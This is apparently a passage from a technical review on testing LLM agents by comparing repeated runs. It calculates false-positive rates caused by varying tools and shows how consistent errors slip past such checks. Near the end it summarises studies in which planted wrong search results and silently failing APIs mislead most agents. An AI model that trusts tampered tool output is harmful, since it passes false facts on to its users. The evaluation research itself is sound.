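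Under the method in the top row, a check that flags results when they form more than one group would flag these three in two of the orders and pass them in the other, even though nothing about the agent or the tool changes.

*VISTA* joins results by chains, which removes the dependence on order. But chains can connect results that have nothing in common. If six runs return shops 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and so on up to 6–10, each list matches the next, so all six form one group even though the first and last lists share no shop.

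Judgements of meaning have the same weakness. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups answers that imply each other, and notes that the groups might depend on the order of comparison. It reports no noticeable problem in practice because the equivalences usually look clear-cut. Search results are likely to be harder to group, since each list can differ from the next by one item while the first and last differ by many.

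A tester can avoid groups by averaging the overlap across all pairs, which gives 0.59 for A, B and C in any order. Another option is to flag the request unless every run matches every other, but then the result depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. All k runs agree with probability 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, so the same system gets a flag 27% of the time with three runs and 57% with eight.

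### Comparing the agent's actions

Anyone comparing an agent's actions instead of its answers has to decide how much detail to include. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study of simulated financial work, scored the same runs at three levels of detail. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times, which gave 200 sets of three runs, 190 of them with complete records. The score for a case is the share of its runs that gave the most common result.

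| What must match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, these percentages cannot fall below 33%, even if every run is different. Each case also had only three possible decisions, so choosing at random would give an average decision score of 63%. The decisions were still much more stable than chance, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is partly because long records can differ in many more ways than decisions can.

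In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always decided to escalate the problem to a person. One run searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation. The explanation sent to the person was also worded differently in each run. The strictest rule counts the missing evidence and the rewording equally as differences, while comparing only tool names misses both.

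The tools in this study were deterministic, so calls with the same arguments returned the same results. With a live search tool, the strictest rule would also count every change in the search results as a difference, and agreement would probably have been even lower.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* examines which of these levels predicts success. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to find an email and schedule a meeting with its sender. All runs used simulated tools that never varied.

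Tool sequence similarity compares the names of the tools. For each pair of runs, it counts the fewest insertions, deletions or substitutions that turn one sequence into the other (the edit distance) and divides by the length of the longer sequence:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence

If one run searches emails, looks up a contact and creates a meeting, and another skips the contact lookup, the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The score for a task is the average similarity over all pairs of runs.

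Argument consistency compares the calls step by step. At each step, it divides the number of argument values that two calls share by the number of distinct values across both. Suppose two calls create a meeting with the same date, time and length but different titles. They share three of five distinct values, so they score 0.6. Calls to different tools score 0.

On deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, tool sequence similarity averaged 0.79, compared with 0.87 overall, and argument consistency averaged 0.52, compared with 0.69 overall. The four San Jose runs would score 1 for tool sequence and 0 for arguments, because each made one map search with a different query.

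The study then scored every run for correctness and split the model-task combinations into two halves by tool sequence similarity. In the more consistent half, with a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Argument consistency did not predict correctness (the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant). The study concludes that differences in arguments are harmless and that its results rule out the explanation that consistent agents are "consistently wrong".

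That conclusion goes too far, because almost a tenth of the runs in the more consistent half still failed. Since 77.1% of all runs were correct, that is roughly 60 of about 260 failures, so a check that flagged only the less consistent half would have missed nearly a quarter of the failures. Most of the runs it flagged would have been correct.

The published averages do not show whether these failures were consistent errors. About six combinations of model and task might have failed all ten times, which would be the behaviour the study claims to rule out, or many combinations might have had one bad run each. If nine runs use three tools and the tenth skips one, the average similarity is still 0.93, high enough to put that combination in the more consistent half. A breakdown of failures by combination would show which of these happened. In either case, an association between consistency and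 correctness across many tasks does not rule out consistent errors on some of them.

The scoring also accounts for part of the association between consistency and correctness. A run counted as correct only if it called every tool the task required, so skipping one reduced both. Arguments were scored less strictly: only the important ones were checked, and often any value that fitted a pattern was accepted. The simulated tools may also have tolerated differences in arguments. The San Jose map tool did not, and the successful run there differed from the three failures only in its arguments.

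A check that requires tools to be called in the same order will flag more runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times per task. The agents were much more consistent in how often they used each type of action than in the order of the actions. One of the two sets of tasks involved browsing the web, so changes to the pages may have caused some of this variation. Order matters when an agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund, but not when it looks up two unrelated facts.

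### Comparing end states

Gupta compares end states by means of what he calls an action metamorphic relation. It has two parts: a change to the wording of the request, and a statement of how the end states of the two runs should be related. In most cases the relation is

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

where S₀ is the starting state, S_f and S′_f are the two end states, and v is a program that returns 1 if the goal has been met and 0 otherwise.

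In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. The simulated database contains two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and v checks that Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper one. If v checks only that reservation, it would also pass a run that booked both flights.

The formula compares verdicts, not the states themselves, so two runs that fail in different ways satisfy it. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents that look for the cause of software bugs. A bug counts as flaky if the share of the faulty code that an agent identifies varies by more than 0.2 between attempts. Of the 120 bugs, 12% were flaky for GPT-6 Astra and 16% for Claude Opus 5.5. But two attempts that pick out different pieces of code, none of it faulty, both score zero and so count as stable. Both rules also need an oracle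 to judge each run.

A tester without an oracle can compare the two end states directly if both runs start from the same state. If fares change between the runs, two sound agents will book different flights. Even identical bookings may have different randomly generated reference numbers. *AgentSkiller* therefore compares the changes a run makes instead of the complete final state, and accepts the run if its changes include all those in a reference solution. It allows extra changes so that harmless additional steps do not count as errors, but the inclusion test alone would also accept an agent that made Bob's booking and cancelled someone else's.

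Comparing end states is least informative when the right action is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service requests. Some airline customers ask for refunds on non-refundable tickets. An agent that checks the ticket and refuses leaves the database in the same state as an agent that does nothing.

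Even when an agent does change something, it can get a good result through a poor process. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents produced a fix that passed the software's tests. They classified 10.7% as lucky passes, with problems such as blind retries or no attempt to verify the fix. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. To compare the agents' steps fairly, they treated different search commands with the same purpose as one action and scored each run against several successful runs of the same task instead of a single correct sequence.

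## False positives: sound agents flagged because a tool varied

If a sound agent makes one tool call and reports the output faithfully, any flag from a consistency check is a false positive. How often this happens depends on the tool.

### The chance that sound runs disagree

Suppose that a tool returns output i with probability pᵢ when it receives a particular call. Two independent calls both return output i with probability pᵢ², so adding up over all the outputs gives

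P(two calls agree) = Σ pᵢ²

and for k calls

P(k calls all agree) = Σ pᵢᵏ

If a check compares the outputs of k runs and requires all of them to match, its false positive rate is 1 − Σ pᵢᵏ. (With a looser comparison rule, pᵢ becomes the probability of a whole group of outputs that the rule treats as the same.)

Testers rarely know these probabilities, but they can measure how often pairs of calls agree and work backwards. Google's top snippet, for example, stayed the same in 88% of the near-simultaneous pairs that Shao and colleagues tested. Take a tool with that rate of agreement and only two possible outputs. If the more common output has probability p, then

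p² + (1 − p)² = 0.88

which gives p ≈ 0.94. Five runs all receive the same output with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 0.72, so the check flags a sound agent about 28% of the time.

The assumption of two outputs makes little difference, since the rate would be 27% if the tool had one usual output and otherwise returned something new each time. It matters more whether all queries vary equally. An average of 88% could also arise if 76% of queries never changed and 24% switched between two outputs with equal probability, and five runs would then produce a flag for 22.5% of requests. If 12% of queries returned something new every time and the rest never changed, the rate would be 12% for any number of runs. So 28% is near the top of the range that fits the measurement.

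Most agents make more than one call. With four such calls per run, two runs receive the same outputs throughout with probability 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60. The false positive rate rises with the number of calls and with the number of runs:

| Runs that must all match | One call per run | Four calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 55% |
| 5 | 28% | 73% |
| 10 | 48% | 93% |
| 20 | 73% | Over 99% |

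If a check requires every run to agree, adding runs makes it more likely to flag a sound agent, because each extra run is another chance for the rarer output to appear. A single disagreement fails the check, however many later runs agree.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* shows the same effect in real agents, although its tools searched a fixed collection and the variation came from the models. Requiring five runs to agree instead of three raised the share of flagged tasks by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model, but the accuracy of the unflagged answers rose by only about one or two points. It follows that 65% to 83% of the extra flags fell on tasks where three runs had already agreed on the right answer.

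A rule that tolerates one dissenting run out of five would cut the false positive rate in the one-call example from 28% to under 4%, but it would also miss a fault that appears in only one of the five runs. Another option is to estimate the share of runs that give the most common answer. This estimate gets more precise with more runs. At 95% confidence, the study's bound on its error is 0.78 with three runs (useless for a number between 0 and 1), 0.43 with ten and 0.30 with twenty.

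### When calls are not independent

The formulas assume that every call is a fresh draw from the same distribution. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* states this condition for whole runs and gives an example of a violation, a shared database that earlier runs have modified.

Hidden inputs that change slowly violate it too. Agreement on Google's top snippet falls to 77% after a week, so someone who measures a tool's variation with quick repeats will underestimate the false positives from comparing today's runs with last week's.

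*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which introduces a set of search tasks called DiscoBench, uses agents that search the web through a commercial service whose index and ranking method are not public. It recommends running all the agents being compared within a short, continuous period, so that they get nearly the same search results.

Calls within one run can also depend on each other. If a single hidden input, such as the server assigned to the run, determines all four outputs, two runs agree on all four 88% of the time instead of 60%.

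When requests are dependent, false positives come in batches, but their average number stays the same. Suppose a tester checks 100 requests, each with a 28% chance of a false positive. If the requests vary independently, the tester will usually see about 19 to 37 false positives. If one shared condition determines whether all the requests are flagged, the tester will see none 72% of the time and 100 the other 28%.

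Test failures in ordinary software also come in batches. A flaky test can pass or fail without any change to the code. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examined 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects, running each project's tests 10,000 times. It found that 75% of the flaky tests failed in clusters, which averaged 13.5 tests each, mainly because of network problems and unstable external services. So when unrelated requests that share a tool are suddenly flagged together, there is reason to check the tool first.

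### How one difference spreads or disappears

The check described so far compares tool outputs. If a check instead compares later calls or final answers, its result depends on what the agent does with a varied output.

The two Google searches about E. Howard Hunt both put Wikipedia first, but one had Amazon in second place and the other had Goodreads. Suppose an agent reads only the top two results, and a user asks how many books Hunt wrote. The runs might continue like this:

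| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first search | Wikipedia, Amazon | Wikipedia, Goodreads |
| Next call | A search for a complete list of Hunt's books | None, because Goodreads lists 85 books |
| Next output | A new set of pages | None |
| Final answer | A total from one of those pages | 85 |

One change in ranking led to a different number of calls, different evidence and perhaps a different answer. These differences would not have arisen if the user had asked for Hunt's date of birth, which is in the top snippet of both lists.

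A search engine can amplify small differences between queries. *RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) altered agents' queries by adding a word, deleting one or substituting a synonym, then measured how similar the results were before and after. Many pairs scored below 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So if a varied output leads the agent to change one word of its next query, the two runs may get very different results, even if the search engine is deterministic.

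Early differences probably matter most. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) observes that each search depends on the evidence retrieved so far, so runs that begin with similar searches tend to stay similar. Jiang and colleagues report that when agents repeatedly tried to diagnose the same software bug, some attempts began by reading different parts of the code. When the evidence for a bug was weak, the starting point could determine which explanation the agent later tried to justify.

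Many differences between runs don't change the agent's final answer. The questions in *When Search Agents Should Ask* have stable factual answers. Variation in the search service changes which queries work and how many the agent needs, but the questions remain answerable. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B took at least four different sequences of actions across ten runs on more than half of the tasks. On 38% of all tasks, it took at least four sequences and its most common answer was still right.

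Agents can also recover from a bad result. Fu and colleagues trained an agent to state what it was looking for before each search and then judge whether the search had found it. When one search returned a novel with the same title as the work the agent wanted, the agent changed one keyword and found the right page. On 8.7% of questions, the larger version of this agent was right in one run and wrong in another, close to the 8.3% for an agent built on GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

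Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, traced differences between runs of a working product, an agent that answers questions about software documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each, and a language model judged that the answers differed in 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs of runs on the same question (24%). In 44% of these 8,092 pairs, the runs first diverged in the searches the agent chose to make. In 20%, the only initial difference was how many searches it sent at once in the first round. The document collection stayed fixed, so nearly all of this variation began with the model, but a difference that begins with a tool can spread in the same way. The study traced only the pairs with different answers, so it does not measure how many differences disappeared before the final answer.

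If that share were known, a tester could estimate the false positive rate for final answers. Let a be the probability that a difference in one tool output changes the answer. For two runs with four calls each, and ignoring differences that cancel out,

P(answers disagree) ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.12a)⁴

With a = 1 the rate is 40%, as before. With a = 0.25 it falls to 11%.

### Why most flags can be false

When faults are rare, false flags can outnumber true ones, as in the METAMON calculation, and a varying tool adds to them. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 cases, of which 100 are faulty, and the check catches 60% of the faults. Compare a false positive rate of 28%, as for five runs with one varying call, with a rate of 5%:

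| | Rate of 28% | Rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases with a flag | 60 | 60 |
| Sound cases with a flag | 252 | 45 |
| All flags | 312 | 105 |
| False discovery rate | 81% | 43% |

If a person needs ten minutes to inspect each flag, finding the 60 faults takes 52 hours at the higher rate and 17.5 hours at the lower one.

For at least half of the flags to be true, the false positive rate could be no higher than 60 ÷ 900, or 6.7%. With five runs and one call per run, a false positive rate of 5% requires a tool whose pairs of outputs agree 98% of the time. With four calls per run, they must agree 99.5% of the time. Google's top snippet is much less consistent than that, so strictly comparing live search results would be a poor way to find faults in an agent like this one.

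Flags can be less reliable for a better agent, because it makes fewer errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports the share of false flags under its best flagging rule for each model. Gemini 3 Pro answered 28% of questions wrongly, and 28% of its flags were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 18.5% wrongly, but 76% of its flags were false. Claude's lower error rate explains only part of this gap, since disagreement was also a weaker sign of error in its runs.

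### Flags that recur when the test is repeated

An obvious way to check a doubtful flag is to repeat the test. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests and repeated those that found violations. People had also inspected a sample by hand. The models worked on fixed texts without tools, so the variation came from the models and the results do not measure tool noise.

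The most common cause of false positives was a faulty change to the input. Some changes altered the text too much, as when a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Others altered it too little to change the answer when the relation required a different one.

Many of the other false positives arose from how outputs were compared. In question answering, 31% of the false positives arose because the comparison rule did not recognise that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same. In a task that asked how two people or things in a text were related, 24% arose because more than one answer was right. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a companion paper on the testing tool, reports that the share of false flags ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation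 and the task.

They then reran each of the 99,099 failed groups nine times with the same inputs. A group is an original input and its altered version. Counting the original failure, 62% of the groups failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness in the models is not a major concern.

That conclusion holds for flags that a single run has already raised, but the sample over-represents groups that fail often. A group that fails in one run out of ten had a one in ten chance of failing the first time and entering the sample. Dividing the count at each failure rate by the chance of inclusion gives a rough estimate that about 250,000 of all the groups, or 44%, would fail at least once in ten runs, compared with the 18% that failed in a single run. Only about 29% of those 250,000 would fail in most runs, and 11% in all ten. A tester who ran every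 group ten times and flagged any failure would therefore see far more unstable results than the rerun suggests.

Recurrence also did little to separate true flags from false ones. Among the manually inspected violations, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false positives failed in all ten runs. Cho and colleagues think the similarity is probably a coincidence, because the kinds of false positive behaved so differently. Of those caused by the altered input, 46% failed every time, since every rerun used the same bad input. For those caused by the comparison of outputs, the share was between 0% and 11%, because a new output often happened to pass.

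The percentages would be different for agents with tools, but the same reasoning applies. A flag caused by a rewording that changes the meaning of a request, or by a timestamp in every output, will recur however sound the agent is. Repeating the test would usually clear a false flag caused by occasional variation in a tool, because a new pair of calls to the tool with 88% agreement would disagree only 12% of the time. But it would also usually clear a flag caused by a real fault that appears just as rarely.

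### What flaky tests teach

Software engineers dealt with unreliable flags long before language model agents existed. Huo and colleagues compare agent tests that pass on one run and fail on the next with flaky tests in software. Google reported on its testing blog in 2016 that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that about 84% of switches from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Most code changes presumably break nothing, so chance failures outnumber real ones, as in the calculation with 1,000 cases.

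Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, handles this by rerunning a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the new version of the code through. This works reasonably well because each test has a known expected result, so a pass is evidence that the code can do what it should. Two agent runs with different answers give no such evidence. A third run may match one of them, but that shows only which answer is more common.

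Dismissing flags as noise can also hide real errors. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, applied methods that predict which tests are flaky to 10,000 consecutive versions of Chromium. The predictions were 99.2% precise, yet developers who ignored every failure that the methods attributed to flakiness would have missed 76.2% of the new faults that the tests had caught. Real faults caused very few of the failures, so the methods could misclassify most of the fault-triggered failures and still be right nearly all the time. More than a third of the faults showed up in tests that were flaky at some other time, so developers would have missed those faults by ignoring flaky tests, even with a perfect list of them.

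One of Chromium's flaky tests timed out after 31 seconds and passed on the second attempt. Developers explained that the test sometimes failed because it used so much memory that the browser's graphics process crashed.

### Whether such a flag is false at all

An objector can use cases like this to deny that variation in a tool produces false positives. The argument has four steps:

1. A user normally sees one run, so the answer they receive can depend on which outputs the tools happened to return.
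2. If two runs give different answers, at least one of the answers is wrong.
3. An agent that answers wrongly on some runs is unreliable, and unreliability is a fault.
4. A flag on two runs that disagree has therefore found a fault.

The first step is correct whenever a difference between runs affects the answer, and a user who gets the worse run is just as affected when the tool caused the difference. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that variation between runs is more than evaluation noise. They found 185 pairs of runs in which the agent followed the same steps but stated contradictory facts.

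Two different answers can both be right, as with two good lists of supermarkets or two share prices from different moments. If they state contradictory facts, at least one is wrong.

The weakest step is inferring that an agent is faulty because its answer is unreliable, which ignores what the agent could have known. Cho and colleagues' companion paper, by contrast, reports a genuine fault. They gave GPT-4o a passage stating that glaciers form in an area called a cirque and asked which geological features glaciers form. The passage does not contain the answer, and the model correctly replied "unknown". When the same passage contained extra spaces, it replied "cirque". A sound model would have ignored the spaces because they carry no information about glaciers. Search results do carry information, so an agent that gave the same answer whatever it found would be useless. If a tool silently omits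 half its results, a careful person relying on it would make the same mistake as the agent.

The objection is still partly right, because an agent can often protect itself by searching again or consulting a second source. Whether it should depends on the stakes. One search is enough for a list of supermarkets, but perhaps not for the dose of a medicine. A developer who wants a second source can require one, and an agent that skips it is then at fault even on runs where its answer is right.

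As with the San Jose runs, most of the dispute disappears once the tester specifies whether the test is evaluating the agent, the agent's documentation for the tool, or the answer the user receives.

| Why the runs disagreed | Test of the agent | Test of the tool's documentation | Test of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One directory of shops timed out without warning, so the agent missed the nearest shop | False positive | True positive if the description promises complete results or omits the time limit | True positive |
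| The same timeout, but the output said "partial results" and the agent did not mention it | True positive | False positive if the description explains the message | True positive |
| The tool returned two different sets of good shops | False positive | False positive, unless the description promises a fixed list | False positive |
| The share price moved between the calls | False positive | False positive if the description says that the price is live | False positive, if each answer gives the time |

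The false discovery rate can differ a good deal depending on whether the check is treated as a test of the agent or of the answer. In the earlier example, 252 of the 312 flags fell on sound agents, so the rate is 81% when the check is a test of the agent. Suppose that the tool caused a wrong answer in a third of those 252 cases, and that all 60 faulty agents also answered wrongly. Then 144 of the flags correctly identify a wrong answer, and the rate falls to 54% when the check is a test of the answer.

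## False negatives: every run wrong in the same way

A consistency check misses an error that every run repeats. Suppose an agent gives the same wrong answer with probability q on each run. Then k independent runs all give that answer with probability qᵏ. If q is 0.9, five runs all agree on the wrong answer 59% of the time, but twenty runs do so only 12% of the time, so more runs help. If q is 1, the runs agree whatever k is, and the check can't distinguish this agent from one that is always right.

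Some errors therefore remain however many runs a tester adds. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests. It is right every time on 700 of them and wrong in the same way every time on 80. On the other 220 it gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise one particular wrong answer. The check passes a request if all the runs agree:

| Runs per request | Requests that pass | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
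|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 168 | 16.8% |
| 2 | 894 | 115 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 799 | 82 | 10.3% |
| 20 | 780 | 80 | 10.3% |

Five runs catch nearly all the errors that this check can ever catch. The 80 consistent errors get through with any number.

Runs repeat an error because they share a cause. The cause may be the model, which may have learned something false or may misread the request. If a user in London asks for a table on 03/04, a model that reads dates the American way will book 4 March on every run instead of 3 April. The cause may also be the tool's code, data or description, as in the San Jose runs.

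### Errors from a shared model

Researchers noticed the problem soon after they began using repeated samples to detect false statements. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a model three times whether 3691 is prime. It is, but the model said no every time. Two answers gave 7 and 13 as divisors and the third gave 7 and 19, so comparing the reasons would have flagged the answers, but comparing only yes or no would not. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly said yes. Rewording the date as "3 April" would also expose the error in the London booking, because "3 April" has only one reading.

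Tan and colleagues later measured how common such errors are. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing. This test is strict but not perfect, since a wrong answer that recurs with probability 0.95 would match in all 15 extra samples 46% of the time.

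They applied the definition to nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. The models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, so the trend may not extend to the best models of 2026.

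They also tested several ways of detecting errors. The figures below, for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, show how often each method rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one (the AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5).

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how widely the samples spread across different meanings) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The probability that the model assigned to its own answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
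| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's activations added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The fall to 0.46 follows almost from the definition, because samples that all agree have no entropy. If every consistent error scored exactly zero, an AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the right answers also scored zero, since a tie counts as half. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples and still did worse on consistent errors, so the problem goes beyond consistency checks.

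In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked 16 models multiple-choice questions in several formats, for instance with the options reordered. One question concerned a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer with the order of the options, while the version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking each model only once would have given both the same score.

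Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether four common detection scores differed between right and wrong answers, and between stable and unstable ones, on three sets of questions. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only six. None of the four scores separated right from wrong on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, where consistent errors were most common. They conclude that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness. That is a little too strong given the six successes, and a test on averages across models does not measure how well a detector works on single answers.

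### Consistent errors in agents

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* shows how much this matters for agents that use tools. Each agent answered 200 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs, which it found with a keyword search over a small fixed collection. Measures of disagreement predicted a wrong majority answer with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores are better than guessing, which would give 0.5, but far too low to rely on.

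The study counts a consistent error when ten runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions and their most common answer was wrong:

| Model | Consistent errors, share of tasks | Consistent errors, share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 25% |

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* gives the shares of errors for Claude and Llama, and the other two can be calculated from its accuracy figures. Claude was the most accurate of the four, but most of its errors were consistent. Switching from Llama to Claude would therefore reduce the number of errors, but a consistency check would find a smaller share of them.

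The definition behind these numbers is looser than Tan and colleagues', since it allows a few of the ten runs to be right. The scoring also marked some right answers as wrong. It accepted an answer only if the answer contained the reference text or the reference text contained the answer, so it rejected "Kelly Osbourne" where the reference said "Kelly Lee Osbourne". One person checked the 52 apparent consistent errors on the hardest questions and judged about 30% to be right answers in different words and the rest to be real errors. With a more tolerant score, consistent behaviour was no longer associated with lower accuracy on those questions.

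It is also unclear how many of these errors came from the model and how many from the search tool. The tool's keyword search always returned the same results for the same query, so a query that missed the right paragraph would miss it in every run that used it. Separating the two causes would require rerunning the failed tasks with the right paragraphs supplied.

Voting does little against errors like these. In Wang and colleagues' work on reasoning problems, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points, but for these agents, voting over three runs raised it by at most two. According to the study of these agents, the gain is small because an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, determines all the later steps. The agents' ratings of their own confidence predicted errors less well than disagreement between runs did, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55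 on a subset of the questions, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement.

### Asking a different model

When every run uses the same model, the obvious remedy is to check the answers with a different one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. This result comes from a single pair of models from different companies, one much larger than the other. Two models that learned from the same misleading web pages may share more of their errors.

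Suppose an agent gives consistent answers to 1,000 questions, 900 right and 100 wrong. If the overlap is 10%, a second model repeats ten of the wrong answers and exposes the other 90. But if it also errs on 10% of the questions that the agent answered correctly, it raises 90 false flags, so half of all flags are false. With a weaker second model that errs on 20% of those questions, 67% of flags are false.

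In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate how well any method could detect errors using only the agreement among one model's samples. Existing methods were already close to this estimated limit. Adding a second model's answers raised the limit, sometimes even when the second model was weaker than the first.

To save money, one proposed method consults a second model only when the first model's samples agree moderately. If the samples agree strongly, the method accepts the answer straight away. This is a sensible way to save calls, but it means that a consistent error never reaches the model that might have caught it. A tester who cares about consistent errors should instead send a sample of the most consistent answers to the second model.

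The best published results for cross-checking are less impressive than they look. Zhang and colleagues combined rewording with a second model and reached AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.970 on two sets of yes-or-no questions. But every number in the prime-number set was prime, so a second model that always output yes would have scored perfectly. On two sets of open questions, their method scored 0.88 and 0.77, which was 0.14 and 0.07 higher than comparing the model only with itself.

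In Tan and colleagues' remedy (the last row of the table of detection methods), the second model reads the first model's answer instead of writing its own. A classifier then uses both models' activations to predict whether the answer is right. In one comparison, larger second models helped more, and among models of the same size, one from a different family helped more. The method needs only one extra pass per answer, but its classifier has to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which requires an oracle. It also needs access to activations, which commercial providers seldom give.

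### Errors from a shared tool

A second model is much less useful when the fault lies in the tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research services, including large biology and literature databases. Each service received a query with a plausible mistake, such as the filter "organism=human" where the database expects "human[orgn]" inside the search term. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one such filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The worst count was 691 times too large. An eleventh service failed silently in another way.

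They then gave agents documentation for nine of these services with one filter name slightly wrong. Agents answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the correct documentation, but gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time with the altered version. Sending every call twice and using the second output still left 89.5% of answers wrong. Dip and colleagues built faults that recur on every call into a set of test services. On these services, agents using seven open models were wrong in 74.0% of runs, or 74.4% with repeated calls. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was wrong in 89.4% of runs.

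Repeating a call works when the fault is temporary. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built a test bench that records an agent's tool outputs and then runs the agent again with one output changed. They wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of 12 kinds of fault. For their weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B, they added software that repeats a failed call:

| Fault in the tool output | Passed without retries | Passed with retries |
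|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Error message from the service | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Permission denied | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Out-of-date data | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| An answer to a different question | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| An empty result with no error | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The changes of one scenario in the lower rows are not meaningful, since the same agent without retries passed eight scenarios with error messages in another round and five in this one. The retry software never reacts to out-of-date data, because nothing in the output signals a failure. The perfect score for denied permissions is an artefact of the benchmark, which corrupts only one call, so the retry succeeds. If the agent really lacked permission, the retry would fail too.

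In one of the out-of-date scenarios, a user wants the most recent figure for India's population. The tool returns 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census, in place of a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. Three of the five agents that Mazumder and Lia tested reported the census figure as current. The other two noticed the year in the output and found the newer number. So two of these agents would disagree with the others and a comparison across models would flag the case, but only because the output included a date. (Recorded tool outputs go out of date in the same way.)

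Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents accept a wrong tool output. They took real web search results and replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor for the current one. Across 14 models, the agent's final response contained the wrong answer in 68.0% of runs. On questions that a model could answer correctly by itself, it still gave the wrong answer from the altered results 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, accepted the wrong answer in roughly half of their runs.

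This limits how many errors a second model can catch. If two agents each independently accept a false search result with probability 0.68, both accept it and report the same wrong answer 46% of the time. Exactly one accepts it 44% of the time, so comparing their answers could flag the error in at most 44% of cases. In practice, the two would agree on the wrong answer more than 46% of the time, because some false results are more convincing than others.

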